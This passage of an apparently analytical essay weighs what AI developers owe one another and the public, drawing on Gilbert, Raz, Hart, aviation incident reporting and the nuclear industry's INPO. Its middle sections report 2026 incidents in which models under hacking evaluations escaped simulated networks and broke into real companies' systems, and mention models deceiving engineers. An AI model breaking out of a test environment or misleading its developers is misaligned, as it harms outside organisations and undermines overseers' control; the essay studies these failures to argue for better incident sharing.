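Gilbert also uses joint commitment to explain why one party can rebuke another. If one of two people walking together rushes ahead, his companion has the standing to demand that he wait, because the commitment he is breaking is hers as well as his. He owes it to her to keep pace. A passer-by may think him rude but has no standing to make that demand. Similarly, each firm that agreed to test the other's models would have a correlative duty to do its part, which the other firm could demand of it.

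These obligations are unlike the moral duties of the passengers on Held's train. Gilbert thinks that a joint commitment creates obligations even if the parties agreed to do something wicked, or if one of them agreed under threat. She accepts that morality may require people to break such commitments. Some philosophers prefer to say that a threatened person owes nothing to the one who threatened her. The agreements between AI developers do not raise this problem, because nobody forced the firms to sign and their aims in signing were good.

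In *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993), Gilbert argues against the simpler view that an agreement is just an exchange of promises. On that view, OpenAI promises to test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic promises to test OpenAI's. If both promises are unconditional, each firm must keep its promise even after the other has broken its own. If each firm promises to test only if the other does, neither has to begin. An ordinary agreement avoids both problems because it requires both parties to act, and what each must do can depend on whether the other has broken its word.

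Better promises can meet much of this objection. Each firm could promise to run its tests by 1 August unless the other has by then refused to run its own. Both firms must then act, and neither has to continue if the other backs out. Goodin's pair of conditional promises also requires both parties to act. People who agree to go for a walk rarely intend anything so complicated, which gives Gilbert's view some support, but lawyers drafting a contract between two companies often do.

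The two views differ more clearly over who can release a party from its obligation. Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If the Forum's six members exchanged promises to share reports, each firm would make one to each of the other five, for a total of 30. Meta could tell Google that it no longer wanted Google's reports, and Google would then owe reports to only four firms. If the six had a joint commitment instead, Meta could not release Google from any part of it without the consent of the others.

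### A member that withholds a report

Suppose a Forum member discovers a jailbreak that probably works on every major model. The member protects its own model and tells nobody.

If members are free to decide each time whether to share, this firm has broken no promise or joint commitment by withholding its report. The other members may be annoyed and may stop sending it their own reports, but the agreement doesn't entitle them to the report. They would have a much stronger complaint if the firm had used one of their reports to improve a product, because every member accepted the limits on use.

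On Gilbert's account, the members could acquire a stronger duty over time. Two people can come to walk together without saying they will, by falling into step and behaving as companions do. Similarly, firms that exchange jailbreaks every month and speak of what "we" share might become jointly committed to sharing, although none of them promised to. The others could then rebuke a firm that read everyone's reports and sent none. But the firms would have to express their readiness to commit, and it is hard to see how they do so while their own industry body keeps describing the sharing as voluntary.

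The promise view can also explain duties that go beyond what was promised. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because they give people assurance, and that we can owe something to those who rely on us even when we have promised nothing. If we have led others to expect something from us, we should at least take reasonable steps to keep them from losing by it, which may only require a timely warning. Suppose the firm has led other members to believe that it passes on every serious jailbreak, and they have cut back their own searches as a result. It then owes them a warning that it holds some back, even if it doesn't owe them the jailbreaks themselves. This seems a firmer basis for complaint than an unspoken joint commitment, since it depends only on what the firm led others to believe.

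If the agreement had been stricter and required members to share every such jailbreak within thirty days, the silent firm would have wronged the other five on either view. Suppose Microsoft, which has business reasons to stay on good terms with the firm, says that it doesn't mind. On the promise view, Microsoft has given up its own claim, and only the other four firms still have claims to press. On Gilbert's view, the commitment remains fully in force, because Microsoft cannot excuse the firm by itself. Her account fits a safety agreement better, because the members would be trying to make all of their models safer, and one firm's indifference would not protect the others.

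On either view, nobody outside the agreement gains a right from it unless the members intended to give them one. SpaceXAI could not demand the report, although the jailbreak may work on its model too. A hospital that criminals attacked using the jailbreak could not demand it either. The hospital might have a strong moral complaint against the silent firm, but that complaint would need a basis other than the six companies' agreement.

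### Sharing to protect the business

A sceptic may doubt that the members share information for safety at all. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three firms were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors who copied their models. The competitors used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, but distillation is called "adversarial" when a rival does it on a large scale in breach of the developer's terms of service. The firms have a commercial interest in stopping this, since a cheap copy takes customers from the original.

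Meserole replies that distillation is also a safety problem. Training on a model's answers transfers its abilities to the copy but not its safeguards. If the copy's maker releases it openly, criminals can use it for cyberattacks. A hostile state can also use copying to speed up its own AI development. Attempts at copying also seem to fit the agreement, which covers threats involving unauthorised access to models.

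The reply shows that the firms can have both motives, and having both doesn't weaken any duty that the agreement creates. A shopkeeper who signs a contract purely for profit still has to keep it. But the cooperation against copying is poor evidence that the Forum's members will share information when doing so hurts them. A firm that tells its rivals about a suspicious customer in China gives up very little, and all of them gain if the copying stops. A firm that reports that its own model deceived its engineers risks more, because the report could embarrass it and help its competitors win customers. The Forum has not published enough to show whether members share such reports.

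Sharing a jailbreak can help developers make each other's models safer for everyone who uses them, whereas developers who share signs of copying are acting together against firms outside the Forum. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that the members want to protect their lead, and that suspicion would make it harder to bring such firms into the agreement later. Meserole himself asks for clearer guidance on what competition law allows the members to share about distillation.

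### Outside assessors at both firms

Firms can also end up with common testing by separately inviting in the same outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees. It compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

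METR therefore works inside both firms and can apply the same methods to each. Each firm has its own agreement with METR, but the two have made no joint commitment to let it in, and neither has promised the other anything. If Anthropic sent METR's staff home before the agreed time, METR could object that Anthropic had broken its word, but OpenAI would have no standing to complain.

This arrangement avoids one of the obstacles that Ehsan describes, because METR doesn't sell a competing model and has little reason to copy one. It does less to address liability, since a written warning from METR would be just as awkward in court as one from a rival. It also doesn't pool reports, because METR presumably can't tell OpenAI about confidential failures at Anthropic. OpenAI can learn from METR's published reports, as anyone else can. To get a common method that covers more of the industry, developers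 might need something like the standards body described in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

An assessor also needs the firm's permission to test its models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about how independent outside evaluators are and how mature the science of testing is. Two weeks later, Antonelli (2026), in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*, described evaluators' concerns that the two firms' control over safety reports could threaten the independence of the tests. Rivals that test each other have less of this problem, because neither depends on the other for work. However, each may gain from making the other look bad, or from an unspoken understanding that neither will.

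## The 2026 testing breaches and the right to pooled incident reports

In 2026, AI models that developers were testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement gives outsiders no claim to a warning. If developers owed it to outsiders to pool what they knew about such failures, that duty must have come from something other than the agreement, possibly a public right to the pooled information.

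### The breaches

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. They switch off some safeguards to see what the model could do without them, and they usually rely on the simulation having no open route to the internet. In 2026 models reached the internet anyway and entered real systems.

The most serious breach was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got into Hugging Face's systems over several days from 10 July and obtained some private data and company credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said the models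 had also used four accounts on other online services.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations and in one case had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September Anthropic described a fourth case, which it had found in August.

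All four of Anthropic's cases occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that supplies such tests to several developers. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website during an Irregular test. The next day Meta reported that its model had breached another company and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta describing the breach as similar to those at other companies. Google was the last to disclose a breach. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google said that it had informed the three companies and that they suffered no damage,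 according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

| Developer | When the breach happened | Who was affected | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Date not public | One website | 4 August |
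| Meta | Date not public | One company | 5 August |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Outside parties it did not name | September |
| Google | May 2026 | Three companies | 18 September |

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found 19 events in its own tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic did things the institute had not authorised. It noticed the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later.

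### What developers could have learned sooner

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found three cases the next day, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the website. Within about a week, OpenAI's disclosure had helped bring other breaches to light, some of them months old. Anthropic initially reached two of its three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

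OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw a model get onto the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the announcement, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If OpenAI had told its rivals in early June, they would have had reason to check their own tests. Anthropic would probably have found its April breach weeks earlier, and the affected organisation could have repaired its systems.

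Pooling might not have prevented any of the breaches. Google's had already happened by the end of May. OpenAI had its own warning and didn't act on it in time, so a similar warning from a rival might not have helped. No one could have shared Anthropic's January case before August, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The most likely benefit of a pool in 2026 would have been earlier discovery and earlier notice to the victims.

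Irregular could see that the same fault had affected several of its customers, so for a few weeks it had the closest thing in the industry to a pooled record of incidents. It says that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular gave no dates or total in its public account of the breaches, and argued that cases arising from a single test scenario were "not materially separate incidents". Irregular sells tests, so it has an obvious interest in a low count. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one.

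### Raz's conditions for a group right

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a way to test whether the public had a right to better. Raz holds that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. He then extends this idea to group rights, meaning rights that a group holds, whether its members hold them together or the group holds them as a single body. A group has what Raz calls a collective right when three conditions are met:

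1. The interests of human beings justify placing somebody under a duty.
2. These are interests that people have, as members of the group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

Raz's main example is national self-determination. One person's interest in living in a self-governing nation can't oblige everyone else to redraw the borders, but the interests of a whole people might.

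To apply the test to pooled reports, we start with people's need to keep their money, their medical records and the services they rely on safe from models that break into computers. We weigh this against the burdens on developers, including staff time, embarrassment, and the risk that criminals learn something useful from a report. A pool can reduce that risk by withholding details until the affected firms have repaired the flaw. The 2026 breaches seem to have done limited harm, so the case for a duty rests mostly on what more capable models could do. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot.

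Next, the interests must be interests in a public good. The public's interest is in what the store is for, which is making models and tests less likely to harm bystanders. That benefit is a public good, even though a store that only developers can read is not. Developers can't easily exclude anyone from the benefit. If models stop breaking into hospitals, a hospital that has never bought an AI product is protected, and its protection leaves no less for the hospital down the road. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparedness for AI failures as a public good for similar reasons. Its benefits are spread thinly over many people, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down or pay for it.

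The public's right, then, would be to this protection, and the pool would be a means to it. If something else protected people equally well, developers would not owe them a pool. People who have never used AI would also hold the right, since a model can break into their systems too.

Finally, one person's interest may not be enough to justify a duty. Suppose a pool would cost the developers $40 million a year and save a billion people an average of 10 cents each. One person's 10 cents can't justify a $40 million burden, but together the billion people would gain $100 million. The figures only illustrate how interests that are each too small to create a duty can count toward one when combined. Raz doesn't derive rights from sums of money, and a gain that exceeds the cost isn't automatically a reason for a duty.

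Hugging Face had an ordinary right to be told who had broken into its systems, because its own interest in knowing was strong enough to give OpenAI a duty to tell it. The public's right is to have the lesson passed on to other developers as well. That right seems to meet Raz's conditions, provided that pooling would protect people about as well as the events of late July suggest.

### Whether the public can hold a right

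The political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes two ways of understanding a group right. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together, and the group has no moral standing beyond theirs. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single body with its own moral standing, much as a company, rather than its shareholders, owns its offices.

Raz's account fits the collective conception, under which a group can hold a right if its members share an interest strong enough to justify a duty. The group doesn't need a common identity or any way of making decisions, so several billion strangers who could suffer from the same kind of failure can hold a right together.

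The public could not hold a right to the incident reports on the corporate conception, because a group must already exist as a distinct body before it can have rights as one, and the public is not such a body. A defender of this conception could say that a state, such as Britain or India, has a right to the reports, but that would leave out people whose governments took no interest. Jones also worries that a group with its own standing could have rights against its own members. For example, a state that held the right to incident reports might keep a flaw secret so that its spies could use it, even though its citizens would be safer if developers fixed it.

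In *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods* (1988), the legal philosopher Denise Réaume questions the link Raz makes between public goods and group rights. She sees no reason in principle why one person couldn't have a right to a public good such as clean air. Whether someone has such a right depends on how their interest compares with the burden on others. She argues that only a group can have a right to what she calls participatory goods, such as the life of a language community, which people can enjoy only by taking part together.

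Protection from runaway models is more like clean air, because each person could benefit from it even if nobody else did. Réaume's argument therefore gives us no reason to treat the public as the holder of this right, so we have to consider individuals instead. Most have too little at stake to have a claim on their own, but a hospital whose intensive care unit depends on computers stands to lose far more than 10 cents and might have one. For everyone else, Jones's collective conception makes the best sense of the idea that the public has a right.

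### The objection from numbers

On Raz's test, whether a group has a right can depend on its size. If 300 million people could benefit from the pool instead of a billion, their combined gain would be $30 million, less than the pool's $40 million cost. They might then have no right to it, although each would be in the same danger as before. This seems wrong to anyone who thinks rights exist to protect people from being outnumbered.

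Part of the answer is that the number of people affected often matters in this way when a protection is expensive. A town may owe a flood wall to a district of ten thousand houses but not to a single house by the river. The owner of the single house faces the same flood, but we wouldn't normally say the town has violated her rights if it offers to help her move instead. Group rights as Raz describes them also leave individual rights in place. For example, Hugging Face's right not to have its systems broken into doesn't depend on how many other companies share its interest.

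These replies are weaker when the duty would place a heavy burden on one person. Suppose the pooled reports named the engineer whose mistake let a model escape, and she could never work in the industry again. If we simply add up interests, a gain of a few cents for each of a billion people could outweigh the loss of her career. It is hard to accept that those people could have a right to have her named.

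The test therefore needs a limit. A natural one is that slight interests should be added together to outweigh a burden only if a rich company can absorb that burden. A pool of reports with names removed stays within that limit.

### Who has to supply the pool

Even if the public has a right to this protection, it doesn't follow that the developers must provide it together. Perhaps each firm has its own duty, or perhaps the state should provide the protection. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that a right to goods or services means little until we know who must supply them.

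Raz replies that we can know a right exists before we know who must act on it. For example, we can be sure that every child has a right to education while parents, cities and governments still disagree about who should provide the schools. The right gives all of them a reason to settle the matter. But the duties still have to be divided, and the right alone doesn't determine how.

The events of 2026 suggest one way to divide the duties. Each developer has to keep records of its failures and hand them over, because only the developer and its testers know about them. The testers may also need a duty to report. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Without full agreement, each side can easily assume that the other will report a problem.

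Other tasks need several firms. The firms have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it, since reports that follow different rules are hard to compare. Mengesha points out that other fields settled such matters in advance. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying incidents, and international health rules set deadlines for countries to report outbreaks. If the developers have a joint duty, it is most plausibly a duty to agree on such rules. Collins would again say that each firm has a separate duty to work with the others towards that agreement.

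A state could host the pool, but most are not ready to. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. If a capable public body does the groundwork, the firms no longer have to do it together, though each must still send in its reports. The objection is therefore correct that the public's right doesn't by itself create a joint duty. That right supports a joint duty only where the work needs several firms and nobody else is doing it.

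### Why consent is unnecessary, and Hart's objection

A duty based on other people's interests doesn't depend on having agreed to it. A driver must take care not to hit pedestrians, although she has never promised them anything. If the public has a right to pooled reports, a developer outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI or DeepSeek, owes its reports just as much as OpenAI does. It could object that reporting would be too burdensome, or that its models are too weak to break into anything. But the fact that it never agreed to report wouldn't excuse it.

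This argument relies on Raz's view that rights protect interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart understood rights differently. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), he imagines a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits from the promise, but Hart thinks the right belongs to her son, because only he can release the man from the promise. In later work on legal rights, Hart explained that the holder of a right controls another person's duty. She can insist on it or waive it, and if the other person breaks it, she can demand compensation or let the matter drop.

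The public can do none of this, because it has no procedure for deciding whether to excuse a developer. On Hart's theory, it is in the same position as the mother. Forum members might owe one another reports, and the public might benefit from them, but it would have no right to them.

Developers could still have a duty to pool their reports without owing it to the public. Hart viewed many criminal-law duties this way, since the victim of a theft can't cancel the thief's duty not to steal. The duty would then need some basis other than a right, such as the developers' ability to prevent serious harm together. Alternatively, a public body could hold the right or exercise it for everyone, as Hart allowed a representative to do for a child. An agency might then excuse a small developer from a deadline or take a large one to court. It might also be lenient with a firm it favoured, and the public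 would have no right of its own to invoke against the waiver.

Neil MacCormick raised a well-known objection to Hart's theory in the 1970s. A baby seems to have a right to care even before anyone has appointed a representative who could waive it. If so, the public can also have a right without being able to waive the duty owed to it. MacCormick's example is persuasive, but a right that nobody can enforce is of little use, so even followers of Raz have reason to want an agency that can act for the public.

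### How pilots pool their mistakes

American aviation learned the value of pooling incident reports from an accident. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

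The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

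Expert analysts read each report and may phone the reporter for details. If there is an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. They date-stamp the slip with the reporter's name on it, return it to the reporter, and remove details from the report that could identify anyone. The report can then go into a database that anyone can search.

The date stamp proves that the reporter came forward in time. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but normally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

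### AI reporting by comparison

Frontier AI has no body like NASA to host pooled incident reports. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own reporting process and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of bad behaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and that an employee overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve outside parties will take longer, although these are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. Kai Chen, a researcher at OpenAI, said the firm was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework.

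Under such a process, the firm decides how to classify an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an incident involving a wiki, which OpenAI classed as misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, which it had handled as a security incident, within days of tracing it, but its leaders reportedly knew about the wiki incident for weeks before the story came out.

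A neutral analyst could also question a firm's explanation. In July Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to operational failures than model failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but developers who learned only the July explanation might have repaired their test environments without looking as hard at their models. Google said it didn't regard its own case as misalignment, and a host with access to both firms' records could have compared the two cases.

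Existing collections of incident reports don't fill the gap. The Forum's members run their own exchange, but its contents are confidential. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, contains an AI-generated summary of a case already in the news. A monitor like this can't collect near-misses that firms keep to themselves, such as what OpenAI's team saw in late May.

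Anonymising reports is harder in AI than in aviation. Any of thousands of pilots might have sent a given report, but there are only a few frontier developers, and an expert could often guess which one wrote it. To make guessing harder, the host could leave out the model's name and publish several reports at once. Competing firms can accept pooling of this kind. American airlines have shared safety data since 2007 through MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps each airline's identity from the others.

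The public also can't judge a firm by reports that don't name it. In its account of the July events, the AI Security Institute named the models, counted the incidents and said when it detected them. Serious breaches need this kind of openness, and a pool should not replace it. NASA's system likewise leaves accidents to official investigators.

AI developers also lack the kind of protection that pilots have when they report incidents. The Record notes that the breaches could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that neither Irregular nor its customers have said whether they informed regulators. A firm that reports a near-miss today may be supplying evidence that could be used against it in court. Rules like the FAA's would protect OpenAI if it had promptly reported what its team saw in May, but they would not protect it from the consequences of the breach at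 Hugging Face. Developers could pay for a neutral host and agree to remove names on their own, but they can't promise one another that a regulator won't act against them over what they report, so governments have to provide that protection.

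## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and duties from joint interests

A careless AI developer endangers its rivals as well as the public, since one accident could damage the whole industry. American nuclear operators faced the same danger after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by the end of that year they had set up a body to inspect each other's plants. They acted on a joint interest, which is a shared interest in an outcome that no party can secure alone. If a joint interest can create a duty, AI developers might owe one another safe conduct even if they never promised it.

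### Why the operators organised

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, two months after the commission's report, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation. Their *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed that the institute set benchmarks, evaluate plants independently and help operators learn from each other's experience.

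Every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. Officials said that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country, so each company's future depended on the worst-run plant. Joseph Rees's history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls the system they built communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry share a code of conduct and put pressure on one another to follow it.

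### Inspections, ratings and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people, who studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection and took home what they learned.

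INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president read every grade aloud to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it immediately. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public. It shared useful lessons with all operators without naming the plant, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, about serious problems at particular plants.

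Good grades also lower operators' insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures. NEIL requires its customers to belong to INPO or to show that they have equally good oversight, and by 2011 no operator had tried to do without INPO. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), operators must have at least $1.06 billion of this insurance for each site, and only NEIL provides it. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but operators have little practical choice because one that left could struggle to keep its licence.

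### The pressure on Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. According to a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group, a later INPO study found 431 shortfalls, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman in January 1986 that standards were "unacceptably low". That June, the NRC's annual report still described the plant's operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety.

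On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty. Philadelphia Electric proposed a reorganisation that left most of the same managers in charge. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in January 1988 Pate wrote that the company's approach was unlikely to change. The company's president resigned in February and its chairman retired in April. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later.

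INPO identified the problems early and helped force out the people responsible. But it had been complaining for more than two years by the time the NRC closed the plant, and Philadelphia Electric had not done enough in response. The company's executives left only once it was losing millions of dollars a month and needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant.

### Whether the plants became safer

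In 2010 INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission figures on how American reactors had improved, which World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at each reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

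It is hard to know how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. The output figure mostly measures reliability. *Changing Business as Usual* concludes only that INPO appears to have helped, and notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

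### The joint interest in numbers

Suppose each of ten firms has a 1% chance every year of an accident that would cost all ten firms 100 each. Each firm then loses an average of 10 a year (10 × 1% × 100). A safety measure that costs 2 a year would halve one firm's risk of an accident. This saves that firm only 0.5 a year on average (0.5% × 100), but it saves the ten firms 5 in total. The table shows a firm's average yearly cost, including the measure if it adopts it.

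| | The other nine don't adopt | The other nine adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm adopts** | 11.5 | 7 |
| **The firm doesn't adopt** | 10 | 5.5 |

If all ten firms adopt the measure, each pays 2 and saves 5, so each is 3 better off than if none did. But whatever the others do, a firm is 1.5 better off if it refuses. An insurer could make adoption the cheaper choice by charging any firm without the measure more than 1.5 extra. NEIL's premiums give operators this kind of incentive.

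The measure can be worthwhile even if some firms don't take part. If five adopt it, each pays 2 and saves 2.5. The five that refuse also save 2.5 each and pay nothing.

### Duty or prudence

A single firm acting only from prudence, as a person does when saving for old age, would refuse to adopt the measure unless an insurer or someone else penalised it for refusing. If a firm ought to adopt the measure even without a penalty, it must be for some other reason.

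The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close this gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people who are disposed to cooperate with other cooperators do better in the long run than people who cheat whenever it benefits them, because others don't want to work with known cheats. Doing one's part would then be both rational and morally required. The argument works best when partners can spot a cheat, as INPO's inspectors often could. But it doesn't easily explain what operators owe to people living near a plant, who have little to offer them in return.

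A joint interest also can't be enough to create a duty, because members of a price-fixing cartel have one too. Ten firms might all profit if they kept their prices high, and each would profit even more by undercutting the others. Yet a firm that cuts its prices does nothing wrong. The nuclear operators' joint interest was also partly in looking safe, whether or not they were. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built its reactor. When damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, other operators pressed them to settle out of court.

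A safety measure differs from a cartel because it protects people outside the industry. If the operators had a duty to police each other, it was mainly because an accident could harm the public. Their joint interest made that duty easier to accept, since a firm can hardly complain that a measure is too burdensome when it gets back 5 for every 2 it spends.

The joint interest may also require less safety than the public needs. Suppose a second measure costs each of the ten firms 3 and halves the remaining risk, from 0.5% to 0.25%. If all ten adopt it, each saves another 2.5, which is less than the 3 it spends, so the firms have no joint interest in the measure. But if an accident would also cost the public 2,000, the measure saves the public 50 a year at a total cost to the firms of 30. Firms that considered only their joint interest would stop after the first measure.

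### Whether the operators had a right against a careless member

If a firm refuses the first measure, it gains 1.5 and the other nine lose a total of 4.5. Under Raz's conditions for a group right, the nine might seem to have a right that the firm adopt the measure, because their interests together may justify a duty that no single firm's loss of 0.5 could.

However, businesses don't usually have a right to be protected from every loss that someone else's carelessness causes them. In 1997 part of an office tower in Manhattan collapsed, and the city closed the surrounding streets. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that nearby shops could not claim compensation if they had lost only business. The nuclear operators feared much the same kind of loss when they worried about losing public trust. A utility with a well-run plant in Georgia could reasonably resent what was happening at Peach Bottom,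 but the people who lived or worked near Peach Bottom had the clearest right to a safe plant there.

The operators had a better claim as fellow members of INPO. By joining, Philadelphia Electric had accepted inspections and the expectation that it would act on them. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, the other members could rebuke it if it did not. Some companies had a legal claim too. According to TMIA, three utilities that co-owned Peach Bottom sued Philadelphia Electric in July 1988 for breaching their ownership agreement, among other claims.

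If a developer hasn't joined any shared safety arrangement, its rivals still have good reason to press it to be careful, and they can point out that it endangers the public. But their joint interest doesn't give them a right to its cooperation.

### Paying for another operator's accident

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay to the public after an accident, and since 1975 it has required operators to contribute to the cost of accidents at each other's plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site has $500 million of ordinary liability insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal shares of the excess, whether or not they were at fault. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

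An operator can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge, and pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion would come to about $47 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors elsewhere in the country would owe about $470 million, spread over two years.

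In all, the scheme can provide about $16.3 billion for one accident, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The cap for an American accident on that scale would be $47.8 billion.

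No operator has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and ordinary insurance covered all of it. This casts doubt on the commentator Jack Devanney's explanation of INPO's origins, which is that the accident made operators realise they were insuring one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that they had been doing so since 1975 without setting up an effective system for policing one another. Fear for the industry's future seems to have motivated them more than the prospect of paying retrospective premiums.

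### Shared liability and insurance for AI

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar scheme for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier firms would pay larger shares, set by a formula that might be based on how much computing power they use and how much they earn from AI. For example, suppose a model does $100 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $40 billion. If the formula gives the three other firms risk scores of 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion.

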